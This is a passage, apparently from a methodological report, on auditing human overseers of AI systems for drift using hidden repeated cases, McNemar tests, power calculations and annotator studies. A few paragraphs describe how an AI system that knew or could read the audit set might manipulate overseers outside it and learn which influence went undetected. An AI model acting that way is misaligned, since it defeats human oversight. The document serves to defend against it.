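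The gap between repeats was at the short end in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight people to rate how similar two AI answers were. Each person saw three pairs again in each round, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. The two rounds, of 41 or 42 items each, took about an hour altogether, so 12 items took roughly nine minutes, which the paper calls a substantial delay. People repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and never moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. Repeats like these are a useful check on attention, and swapping the answers made it harder to copy the earlier rating. But they can't detect drift, because nine minutes is too short for judgments to drift.

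A long interval also has drawbacks. The auditor learns of a problem later, some overseers will have left, and the correct verdict on some cases may have changed. For most teams, two or three months is a reasonable compromise.

### When judges know that someone is checking

In the 1970s, psychologists tested how being checked affected observers trained to record behavior with a fixed set of codes. *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data* (Reid, 1970) compared observers' records with a standard and found a much poorer match when the observers believed that nobody was checking. *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues, 1973) used two assessors who applied the codes slightly differently. When observers knew which assessor was checking them, their records moved toward that assessor's way of applying the codes.

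Both effects would damage an audit. If overseers take more care over cases they recognize as audit cases, the audit can miss that their ordinary verdicts have become careless. Overseers who know what result the auditor hopes for may produce it, for example by giving the verdicts they think they would have given in January. The danger is greatest if conditions differ between the two dates. An announced session in January followed by hidden cases in July could make standards appear to have slipped even if they hadn't changed. The January cases should therefore also arrive unannounced in the ordinary work.

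Hiding the repeated cases doesn't require deceiving anyone. An employer can tell overseers that some of their cases will come back, without saying which or when. If they respond by treating every case as a possible audit case, that's a good result. The audit only requires that they can't tell the repeated cases from the rest.

Overseers could recognize the repeated cases in several ways. An AI assistant normally displays its advice, but the audit needs unaided judgment, so a case without advice would stand out. A request for a written reason would also stand out if overseers had to give reasons only for audit cases. The auditor should therefore hide the advice and ask for reasons on some ordinary cases as well. The drawback is that the team loses whatever help the assistant gives on those cases. The AI system's style may also have changed since January, which would make its older answers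 easy to recognize.

### Disguising a case without changing it

A small share of repeated cases is harder to notice and takes less time away from new work, but the auditor needs longer to collect enough verdicts. In the study of AI answers, about 7% of the items were repeats.

Shuffling the cases takes almost no effort. Haygood and Evans explain that people remember the first and last items best, and that recognizing one item helps them recognize the next if the order is unchanged. Position also affects judgment for reasons unrelated to memory. They describe an analysis of six reading studies in which radiologists became less likely to detect disease, or less likely to raise false alarms, later in sessions of 60 or 100 cases, but not in sessions of 27 or 50. If the auditor put all the repeated cases at the end of a long day, fatigue could be mistaken for drift. Spreading them randomly through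 short sessions avoids this.

Reversing the options is useful when overseers choose the better of two answers, because someone who vaguely remembers picking the left one can't repeat that choice by picking left again. But many people lean toward one side when the answers are about equally good, so reversal also causes flips that have nothing to do with their standards. If the auditor randomizes which answer starts on the left, these flips should mostly cancel in the directional shift, though they still add noise.

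Rewording the repeated cases disguises them more, but it is riskier. The hate speech experiment tested an extreme version, in which bilingual annotators saw half of the repeated items in English one time and in German the other. The researchers expected more inconsistency on the translated items, but people repeated 76.9% of their labels on those and 72.3% on items that stayed in the same language. So remembering the exact words probably wasn't what kept people consistent after two weeks or more. But agreement was somewhat lower overall on the German texts, and the researchers suspected that translation had made some of them more ambiguous.

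An auditor who rewords a case can't be sure whether a changed verdict came from a change in the judge or from the new wording. As a precaution, the auditor can have people outside the team judge both versions, and discard any case on which their verdicts differ more often than they do for exact repeats. Rewording is still a bad choice if the suspected corruption concerns style. If overseers may have come to mistake smooth writing for accuracy, for example, the auditor has to keep the writing as it was and can change only incidental details in the request, such as names and places.

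Matched new cases avoid the problem of memory. The auditor collects a pool of similar cases in January and randomly holds some back, so that the overseer first sees them in July. Evans and colleagues assigned their X-rays this way, with some appearing only in the first phase, some only in the second and some in both. If the overseer's standards haven't changed, its July acceptance rate on the held-back cases should match its January rate on the others, apart from chance, because the assignment was random. If the rate has risen on the new cases but not on the repeated ones, the overseer may be repeating old verdicts from memory. Including new cases also makes the repeats harder to recognize, because an answer in January's style could be either new or repeated. However, new cases give a less precise comparison, because cases vary in difficulty, and they can't show which individual verdicts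 flipped.

The software must also hide the earlier verdict. Review tools often display a case's history or let users search for similar cases, and either feature would reveal the January answer. Telling people to ignore that answer isn't enough. The auditor should remove a case from the audit set after showing an overseer the two conflicting verdicts and asking about them.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, avoids repeated cases because retesting takes time and money, and the extra work may make annotators tired and careless. He proposes checking whether a judge's preferences form a consistent order. Someone who prefers answer 1 to answer 2, and answer 2 to answer 3, shouldn't prefer answer 3 to answer 1. Random choices pass this test 48% of the time when ties are allowed, but 75% of the time when the judge must always pick a winner, so passing is then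 weak evidence of consistency. The test also can't detect drift, because an overseer who ranked answers by accuracy in January and by polish in July could be perfectly consistent on both dates.

### Who should hold the audit set

One person should keep the cases, the earlier verdicts and the schedule. This custodian shouldn't belong to the overseers' team, whose members might learn the cases in conversation, or to the team that builds the AI system, which has an interest in a clean result. The overseers' manager doesn't need to know the dates. The custodian can also give an outsider the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that any later edits can be detected.

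The AI systems under oversight shouldn't have access to the audit set either. An assistant that can search past reviews might find the January verdict and mention it while the overseer reviews the case. If developers train a system on the January verdicts, its advice on similar cases will reflect them, which could keep the overseer's answers on the audit set steady while other judgments drift. The custodian should keep the audit set out of training data, search indexes and the logs that AI agents can read.

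Secrecy matters even more if a system is influencing the overseer deliberately, as in Wei Dai's second problem. A system that knew the audit cases could leave the overseer's views on those cases alone and try to change its views on everything else. If it could also read the results, it would learn which attempts at influence had succeeded undetected, the kind of feedback Dai thinks gives attackers their advantage.

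### A schedule for one team

In one example, six overseers each judge 40 AI-written answers a day, five days a week. In week 17 they will get an AI assistant that comments on each answer. Before week 1, the custodian collects 180 answers of the same kind and divides them at random into sets A, B and C of 60 answers each. The custodian does this separately for each overseer. Different overseers then see the same answer in different months, so they are less likely to notice repeats by comparing notes.

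| Weeks | Assistant | Audit cases among each day's 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Not yet in use | 3 from set A, first time |
| 5–12 | Not yet in use | None |
| 13–16 | Not yet in use | 3 from set A, second time; 3 from set B, first time |
| 17–24 | In use | None |
| 25–28 | In use | 3 from set B, second time; 3 from set C, first time |

Throughout the 28 weeks, overseers write a short reason for 12 of each day's answers, always including any audit cases. From week 17, the software also hides the assistant's comments on those 12. It does this even in weeks without audit cases, because otherwise the first answer without comments would reveal the audit. Each repeated case comes back 12 weeks after its first appearance, at a random point in the day and among different answers.

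Flips in set A give the background rate over 12 weeks without the assistant. Flips in set B give the rate over another 12 weeks, with the assistant in use for at least the last eight. Overseers see each repeated case twice, with the same gap, so memory should affect the two sets about equally. The auditor can also compare the overseers' acceptance rates when they first see each set, in weeks 13–16 for set B and weeks 25–28 for set C.

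The audit uses 300 of each overseer's roughly 5,600 verdicts. Losing the assistant's comments on 12 of every 40 answers will probably be a bigger drawback for the team. The team could hide the comments on fewer answers, but the audit cases would then be easier to pick out.

In week 29 the custodian checks whether the overseers recognized the repeated answers. Each overseer looks at 20 answers from set B and 20 from set C, and says which ones had come up twice. Guessing would get about 20 of the 40 right. An overseer who gets 30 right was recognizing repeats, and the auditor should give that person's flip rate less weight. The custodian then retires sets A and B and the 20 answers from set C that the overseer has just seen. The other 40 answers in set C now have one verdict each, and the custodian can bring them back in weeks 37–40.

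## How many repeated verdicts it takes to see a small shift

Under the example schedule, the auditor has 360 repeated verdicts from six overseers for the period before the AI assistant arrives, and another 360 for the period after. These are enough to detect a large shift, but far too few to detect one of 3 percentage points.

### Counting flips in each direction

The share of verdicts that stay the same doesn't show whether a judge has become more lenient or stricter overall. In the example from January and July, 14 verdicts flipped toward acceptance and 11 toward rejection. If all 25 had flipped toward acceptance, agreement would still have been 75%, but the acceptance rate would have risen by 25 points instead of 3.

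A test that McNemar introduced in 1947 compares the flips in the two directions. Let *b* be the number of cases that went from reject to accept, and *c* the number that went from accept to reject. If the flips are only noise, each is equally likely to go either way, so the auditor can treat them as *b* + *c* coin tosses and compute

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Noise alone puts *z* beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In the example, *z* is 3/5 = 0.6 (P = 0.55), which is no evidence of a shift. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that cases with unchanged verdicts don't affect the test. The size of the shift does depend on them, because it is measured across the whole set. If 25 verdicts flip, the split must be at least 18 to 7 to be significant, which is a net shift of 11 points in a set of 100 cases but only 1.1 points in a set of 1,000.

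When few verdicts flip, the version of the test matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients whom doctors assessed before and after a therapy. Sixteen changed for the better and six for the worse. The formula above gives P = 0.033, but an exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives P = 0.053. The exact version is too cautious. Even with 100 pairs, its false alarm rate was barely above 3% instead of the intended 5%, so it misses real changes. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided P value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they tried. For the split of 14 to 11, the exact P value is 0.69 and the mid-p value is 0.56.

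### The number of pairs for a given shift

To plan an audit, score each pair of verdicts +1 for a flip toward acceptance, −1 for a flip toward rejection and 0 for no flip. The average score is the net shift δ. If ψ is the share of cases that flip, the scores have variance ψ − δ², or simply ψ when there is no shift. An audit has a good chance of detecting δ if δ is large compared with the random error in the average of *n* scores, which leads to

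$$n=\frac{\left(z_1\sqrt{\psi}+z_2\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *z*₁ depends on the significance level and *z*₂ on the power, which is the probability of detecting a shift of size δ if it exists. For a two-sided test at 5% with 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. *The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, credits the formula to Connor (1987) and describes it as slightly conservative, meaning that it gives a few more pairs than necessary.

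| Share of cases that flip | 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 pairs | 312 pairs | 77 pairs |
| 25% | 2,178 pairs | 783 pairs | 194 pairs |

The crowdworkers' flip rate was close to 25%, so the bottom row is the safer one to use. At that rate, an audit of 100 cases has only about a 9% chance of detecting a 3-point shift. It reaches 80% power only for shifts of about 14 points or more.

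With 360 pairs, the example schedule could detect a shift of about 7.4 points in one period. But the auditor also wants to know whether the shift is larger with the assistant than without it. Both measurements have random error, so the difference between the two shifts has to be about 10 points for the audit to detect it reliably.

The flip rate is the hardest number to guess in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its possible range when two tests examine the same patients. The minimum is the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 43% − 40% = 3%. The maximum is the rate for two unrelated verdicts, here 49%. The required number of pairs is roughly proportional to the flip rate, so the auditor should measure that rate. Partway through, the custodian can count the flips without looking at their direction, so that the decision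 to add cases can't favor one result, and add cases if there are more flips than expected.

### Many verdicts from a few judges

The formula treats every pair as independent evidence, but 60 pairs from one overseer are less independent than 60 pairs from 60 overseers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares patients' answers with their relatives' answers. It states that the ordinary McNemar test underestimates the random error when each patient and relative answers several questions.

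The usual correction multiplies the required number of pairs by the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of pairs from each overseer, and ρ is the correlation between the scores (+1, 0 or −1) of two pairs from the same overseer, not between the verdicts themselves. Constant leniency affects both verdicts in a pair and cancels out, so the scores are correlated only to the extent that some overseers shift more than others. If overseers' individual shifts have a standard deviation of τ, ρ is about τ²/ψ. With a flip rate (ψ) of 25%, ρ is about 0.01 when τ is 5 percentage points and about 0.05 when τ is 11.

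These small correlations substantially increase the number of pairs needed. With 60 pairs from each overseer and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1.59, so detecting a 5-point shift takes 1,245 pairs (21 overseers) instead of 783. With ρ = 0.05, it takes about 3,090 pairs (52 overseers).

Giving the same six overseers more cases won't solve the problem, because they can never provide more information than 6/ρ independent pairs, which is 600 when ρ is 0.01. The same limit affects studies in which people rate computer-written text. The simulations in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) all used 100 documents and three judgments per summary, but power dropped sharply when only a few annotators shared the work. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a major language-processing conference in 2019 was three workers and 100 items. Such a study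 can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

The auditor needs the correction for judges to draw a conclusion about overseers in general, such as whether this assistant tends to shift the judgments of people who work with it. If an employer only wants to know whether its own six overseers have shifted, those six are the whole group of interest, and the differences between them aren't a source of sampling error.

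Clustering by case still matters. Suppose all six judge the same 60 answers, and one answer relies on a drug study that a journal has since retracted. All six may change their verdicts on it for the same reason. If the scores on a shared case have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, and the 360 pairs give as much information as 180 independent ones. Using many different cases reduces this problem.

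The following invented results show why an auditor should look at each overseer separately before combining them. Each overseer judged 60 cases twice.

| Overseer | Reject to accept | Accept to reject | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | +19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 56 | 34 | +22 |

The ordinary McNemar test on the totals gives *z* = 2.32 (P = 0.02), apparently good evidence that the overseers have become more lenient. The mesothelioma study used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues, which treats each judge as one unit. When everyone judges the same number of cases, it simplifies to

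$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)\right)^2}{\sum_k (b_k-c_k)^2}=\frac{22^2}{366}\approx 1.32$$

where *k* runs over the judges. This gives P = 0.25. The P value is only approximate with so few judges, but it's easy to see why the evidence has weakened, since one person accounts for almost the whole shift. Overseer 1 has almost certainly changed, and the auditor should find out why. The table gives hardly any reason to think that the assistant makes overseers more lenient in general.

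### Models with a term for each judge and case

A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of clustering at once. A suitable model for the probability that overseer *i* accepts case *j* at time *t* (0 for January and 1 for July) is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})}=\alpha+\beta t+u_i+v_i t+w_j$$

Here β is the average shift, *u*ᵢ is the overseer's usual leniency, *v*ᵢ is how far that overseer's shift differs from the average, and *w*ⱼ is how acceptable the case is to overseers in general. The model estimates how much *u*, *v* and *w* each vary, instead of fitting an unrelated number for every overseer and case. It can also use incomplete data, such as that from an overseer who left in May.

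*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model with a term for each annotator, like *u*, and a term for each dialogue, like *w*. That works for measuring how reliable ratings are, but an audit also needs *v*. Without it, the model gives every overseer the same shift, and its estimate of the average shift for the six overseers in the table would show little uncertainty. If a case may affect several overseers in the same way, as the retracted drug study would, the model also needs a term for how far each case's shift differs from the average.

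An auditor who suspects that overseers have come to favor confident wording can add one term to the model for confident answers and another for whether their acceptance changed more than that of hesitant answers. But a model can't make up for having too few judges, because the uncertainty about β depends on the estimate of how much *v* varies, and six people give only a very rough estimate.

### Testing more than once

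If an employer audits every three months and tests each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, assuming the overseers never change and each audit uses fresh cases. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, so each of the four needs P < 0.0125. Detecting a 3-point shift at a 25% flip rate then takes about 3,100 pairs per audit instead of 2,180. If the auditor is repeatedly checking a single growing set of data, they can use sequential rules to set a very strict threshold for the early checks and keep the last one close to 5%.

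Comparing every later snapshot with the same January snapshot can also make one unusual month look like a steady shift over three audits. If the overseer was stricter than normal in January, its verdicts in April, July and October will all seem more lenient. Repeated shifts in the same direction are much better evidence when each audit has its own first snapshot, as sets A and B do in the example schedule.

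Splitting the cases by type also multiplies the tests. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* compared five language models on the same 100 items about orthodontics, using McNemar tests for pairs of models and Holm's adjustment for multiple tests. An auditor with four types of case can do the same. The smallest of the four P values has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and the auditor stops at the first one that misses its threshold.

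### When the audit finds no shift

A finding of "no significant shift" may only mean that the audit was too small to detect one. In the example with 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about −7 to +13 percentage points. The overseer may not have changed at all, or its acceptance rate may have risen by 13 points since January, so an employer who is reassured by this result could be badly wrong.

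To support a claim that nothing important has changed, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a shift would matter. If this threshold, called the equivalence bound, is 5 points, the 90% confidence interval for the net shift must lie entirely between −5 and +5. The auditor can then rule out a larger shift in either direction, with a 5% risk of error. The interval in the example is far too wide to fit within those bounds.

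If there is no true shift and 25% of cases flip, an audit needs about 860 independent pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. For equivalence within 3 points, it needs about 2,380. Clustering raises both numbers.

The bound should depend on what the verdicts are for. A 5-point shift may not matter for a team that reviews a few drafts a week, but it may matter a lot if developers train a model on the verdicts and the training amplifies the shift. The auditor should set the bound before seeing the data, because afterward they can always choose one wide enough to pass. They should also set a bound for each kind of case that matters, since opposite shifts can cancel in the total.

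### Choosing cases by their earlier verdict

So far the auditor has chosen the cases before anyone judged them. Building an audit set from old records takes less work, and the auditor may want to include equal numbers of accepted and rejected cases because rejections may be rare. Balancing the set this way can make a large shift appear where none exists.

Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of cases on each occasion. Of every 100 cases, it accepts 85 both times, rejects 5 both times and flips 5 in each direction, so there is no net shift. The auditor then picks 90 earlier accepts and 90 earlier rejects from the records and presents them again.

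| | Accepts later | Rejects later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted earlier | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rejected earlier | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 130 | 50 | 180 |

The overseer hasn't changed, although acceptance appears to have risen from 50% to 72% and McNemar's test gives *z* = 5.7, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a shift. Acceptance appears to have risen because the overseer accepted half of the earlier rejections when it judged them again, and the auditor had collected far more of those cases than ordinary work contains.

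Weighting each group by its share of the records removes the false shift. Earlier accepts made up 90% of the records, and 5/90 of them flipped, which is 5% of all cases (0.9 × 5/90). Earlier rejects made up 10%, and 45/90 of them flipped, which is also 5% of all cases (0.1 × 45/90). The flips go in opposite directions, so the net shift is zero.

Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, studied this error because examination bodies rescore old answers to check whether their raters have drifted. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that choosing answers by their earlier score can distort both the agreement rate and the standard test for a change in the average. They also warn that reweighting corrects the expected value of a statistic but doesn't guarantee its usual sampling distribution.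 So an auditor shouldn't put a reweighted table through McNemar's test. The random error has to come from each group separately. In the example it is

$$\sqrt{0.9^2\cdot\frac{\frac{5}{90}\cdot\frac{85}{90}}{90}+0.1^2\cdot\frac{\frac{45}{90}\cdot\frac{45}{90}}{90}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. A simple random sample of 180 cases would have an error of 2.4 points, so there's nothing wrong with sampling by earlier verdict if the auditor analyzes it correctly.

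The same error can hide a real shift. Suppose the overseer becomes stricter and now rejects 10% of the cases it earlier accepted, while accepting 40% of those it earlier rejected. Overall acceptance falls from 90% to 85%. But in a sample of 80 earlier accepts and 20 earlier rejects, 8 accepts become rejects and 8 rejects become accepts, so acceptance appears to stay at 80%. McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023) note in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* that a poorly chosen sample can have "effectively zero power."

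They also show that Cohen's kappa doesn't avoid the problem, even though it adjusts for chance agreement. In their example, raters pass 80% of answers and score exactly as before.

| Earlier passes in the sample | Later passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | 87% | 0.41 |

As the share of earlier passes increases, agreement rises and kappa falls, even though the raters behave identically in all three rows. The odds ratio (the product of the two agreeing cells divided by the product of the two disagreeing cells) stays at 13.5 in all three. But it measures how closely the two sets of scores are related, so it can't replace a test of direction.

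Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested ways of detecting drift in a large simulation with 50 to 1,000 answers per dataset. The standard paired tests worked when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original scoring. They produced far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of answers from each score, especially if some scores were rare. A mixture of the two designs also usually produced too many. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American school testing program, uses a similar mixture to get enough answers with rare scores.

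Their solution uses second scores that other raters gave to a sample of answers on the first occasion. For each original score, the analyst compares these second scores with the scores from the later occasion. The answers in both groups had the same original score, so chance reversals should affect them equally. False alarms averaged about 2%, below the intended 5%, whatever the mix of scores in the sample. The best version detected 79% of real changes on average, but most of the simulated shifts were at least half a standard deviation of answer quality, which is larger than an auditor would usually be looking for.

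An overseer audit can do the same with two snapshots from before the AI assistant arrived. In the example with 90% acceptance, the overseer accepts half of the cases it had rejected when it judges them again. If the figure is still about half after six months with the assistant, those cases show no sign of a shift. A rise to 70% would be evidence of a shift, as long as the interval between verdicts was the same.

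### Whether to use borderline cases

Verdicts on borderline cases flip more often, which raises the number of pairs an audit needs, but they also respond more strongly to a change in standards, which lowers it. A simple model suggests that the second effect is larger. Suppose an overseer forms an impression of each answer, with normally distributed random error, and accepts the answer if the impression is above a threshold. If the threshold drops enough to raise a borderline answer's chance of acceptance from 50% to 60%, the same drop raises a 95% chance to only 97.1%.

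About 50% of borderline answers flip, compared with fewer than 8% of clear ones. But the auditor needs only 390 borderline pairs to detect the change, versus about 1,300 clear ones. The required number of pairs is proportional to the flip rate and inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so the larger shift in borderline answers outweighs their higher flip rate.

To take advantage of this, the auditor needs cases on which individual overseers waver. The auditor can find them by having people outside the team judge a pool of cases twice and using the ones on which they changed their minds. Disagreement between people isn't enough, because two overseers can hold firm and opposite views about a case and never flip. The auditor also shouldn't pick cases on which the overseer under audit has already flipped, since that is another way of sampling by earlier verdict.

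The shift on a borderline set will be larger than in ordinary work. If 20% of the overseer's usual cases are borderline and shift by 10 points, while the rest shift by 2, the overall shift is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points. An employer that read the 10 points as a general increase in leniency would overestimate the effect on its training data.

The audit should also include some clear cases, because the model's assumption that one threshold shifts for all answers could be wrong. An overseer that has come to trust one kind of dangerous advice might start accepting answers it once clearly rejected, while judging borderline answers as before. Verdicts on clear cases flip so rarely that even a few flips can be informative. If five verdicts flip and all five go from reject to accept, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives P = 0.03.

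## Gold questions and calibration meetings in labeling work

Organizations that buy labels in bulk have long checked their annotators, usually without asking anyone to judge the same case twice. They use gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into ordinary work, and calibration meetings, where annotators discuss difficult items until they interpret the instructions the same way. Both cost less than collecting a thousand repeated verdicts. But gold questions measure how far a judge's answers are from someone else's, and a meeting can shift everyone's standards at once.

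### How gold questions work

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical design from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task had 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a phrase correctly described part of a picture. Three of them, at random positions, were gold questions, whose answers the researchers had marked by hand. The researchers chose items that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as the phrase "A very tall sailboat" attached to a picture of a woman in a white dress. They prepared 11,290 gold questions so that workers couldn't memorize them.

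A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 gold questions that they answered correctly. If it fell below a threshold, the system rejected the whole task, unless the worker had answered all three of that task's gold questions correctly. That exception let workers recover from a low rating. The researchers randomly assigned workers to a strict threshold of 96%, which allows one error in 30, or a lenient one of 70%.

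The threshold had no significant effect on accuracy, which averaged between 93% and 95% in every condition, but it did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who had the strict threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped once they fell below it. An auditor who looked only at the remaining workers would find that their answers closely matched the key, partly because workers whose answers matched it less had left. Auditors of overseers should therefore keep the records of people who quit or lose the job.

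Gold questions catch carelessness quickly. Someone who clicks at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting three yes-or-no questions right, and almost no chance of keeping that up. Smaller differences in accuracy are much harder to detect. A worker who is right 94% of the time, the average in the researchers' pilot, has about a 54% chance of making at least two errors in 30 questions, which would put them below the strict threshold.

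Organizers can also train annotators on items with known answers. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, candidate annotators labeled 34 utterances, saw the reference labels and revised their own. Average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3% among the 12 candidates selected. The paper warns that the second figure measures how people responded to the reference and isn't evidence of independent reliability. To find out what the candidates had learned, the organizers would have to test them on new utterances without showing them the answers.

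### Distance from a key and distance from an earlier verdict

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how researchers report their use of annotators, groups gold questions and repeated questions together as quality control. The two kinds of question measure different things, as the possible outcomes for one item with two labels show.

| January verdict | July verdict | Gold result in July | Comparison with January |
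|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the key | Matches the key | Pass | No flip |
| Matches the key | Differs from the key | Fail | Flip |
| Differs from the key | Matches the key | Pass | Flip |
| Differs from the key | Differs from the key | Fail | No flip |

An overseer who scores 90% on the same gold questions in January and July may have changed none of their answers, or as many as 20% of them. If the errors were all too harsh in January and all too lenient in July, the overseer has become much more lenient with no change in score. The employer should therefore store each answer as well as the score.

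A correct answer key lets an auditor confirm that a verdict improved when the overseer moves from a wrong answer to the right one. Comparison with an earlier verdict shows only that the answer changed. But the hardest questions that overseers face have no key, so an overseer might grow steadily more lenient about borderline safety advice while answering every gold question correctly.

The key may also be wrong. Published answer keys contain many errors, as a later section describes. When the key is wrong, an annotator who gives the right answer loses marks, and one who wants to keep the job has a reason to learn the mistake. Keys can also change, because the standards of the people who write them may drift. *DeliChess* revised its reference after early candidates had trained on it. It had kept the version each candidate saw, so it could recalculate the agreement figures, and none changed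 by as much as a percentage point. An organization that overwrites its old keys can't make this check.

A stock of 11,290 gold questions is too large to memorize, but annotators may still recognize the questions. A sailboat label on a woman in a dress is an obvious test, and a worker could learn to watch for such absurdities while skimming the rest. If an AI assistant's advice stays on display during gold questions, an overseer could also copy it and pass every one that the assistant answers correctly.

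### Crowdworkers who stayed steady for months

The best long-run evidence on annotators' quality predates today's AI assistants. Hata and colleagues analyzed more than five million image descriptions that 2,674 people wrote over nine months. They also analyzed three months of work on two related tasks, writing questions and answers about images and checking whether those were accurate. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy hardly changed.

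| Task | Start of a person's work | End |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with a majority of workers, so these figures would have stayed the same if everyone had become more lenient together. The researchers had partial evidence against such a shift. Six months after the original work, they sent 15,000 of the items to three new workers each, and the new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time. If the experienced workers had shifted as a group, people without their experience should have disagreed with them more often. The researchers also judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority on 98.2%. But the questions were about visible facts, such as whether the zebras in a picture have stripes, and standards for judging such facts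 have little room to change.

About 7% of the workers who described images began writing phrases that would fit almost any picture. Other workers marked these phrases as correct because they were true, so the accuracy figures didn't show the change. The researchers found it only by measuring how often each person reused the same pairs of words.

Hata and colleagues concluded that a worker's first five tasks predict later quality well, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, and that employers can ask fewer gold questions of people who have proved reliable. This may be good advice for labeling work, but it would reduce checks on overseers just when an AI system has had time to influence them.

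### Falling agreement in a Setswana project

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two students therefore chose the same label for about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

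The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet.

| Time between labels | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Drift probably doesn't explain most of the fall in this table. If each student's standard drifts, the standards behind labels from different weeks have had more time to separate, but that separation should build up gradually. More than half of the fall occurs between the first row and the second, and standards are unlikely to change that much within an hour and then stay the same for the rest of the day.

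The 901 tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of one another look like the unusual group. The students typically took about 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, so they must have been only a few tweets apart and were probably working in the same session. The software hid their labels from one another, but they may have talked. A kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high for independent work on this task, because the researchers consider the boundary between negative and neutral tweets truly ambiguous.

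The time between labels also depends on the batch, averaging less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last. Tweets with short gaps therefore tended to come from the beginning, when the students were fresh. Abdulmumin and colleagues didn't compare short and long gaps within one batch, which would have separated the effect of the gap from that of the batch. They have released the timestamps, so someone else could make the comparison.

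They suggest workload as a cause. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, in the fifth batch, when the students had end-of-term tests and deadlines. The last batch ran into the end of the semester. Busy students might spread the work over more days and do it less carefully, in which case the long gaps wouldn't be causing the disagreement.

The researchers found a sign of carelessness in the order of the labels. The average unbroken run of one label grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the students. But longer runs don't require carelessness. If a student uses the labels in shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and judges each tweet independently, the average run is about

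$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If each label were independent of the one before, with 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, close to the final dataset, the average run of identical labels would be 1.6 tweets long. If a student drifted to labeling 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the average would rise to 1.85. Longer runs could therefore also result from a drift toward one label. Comparing each student's share of neutral labels from batch to batch would be a simple way to check for this.

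The study is good evidence that agreement fell, but nobody labeled a tweet twice under comparable conditions, so it can't show that any student's standard changed. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend a small version of the audit for future projects, in which annotators relabel a fixed set of training items before each new batch. Items that nobody has discussed would be better, because the students had already discussed the training items and settled their disagreements about them, and might remember the agreed answers.

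### When the majority is the answer key

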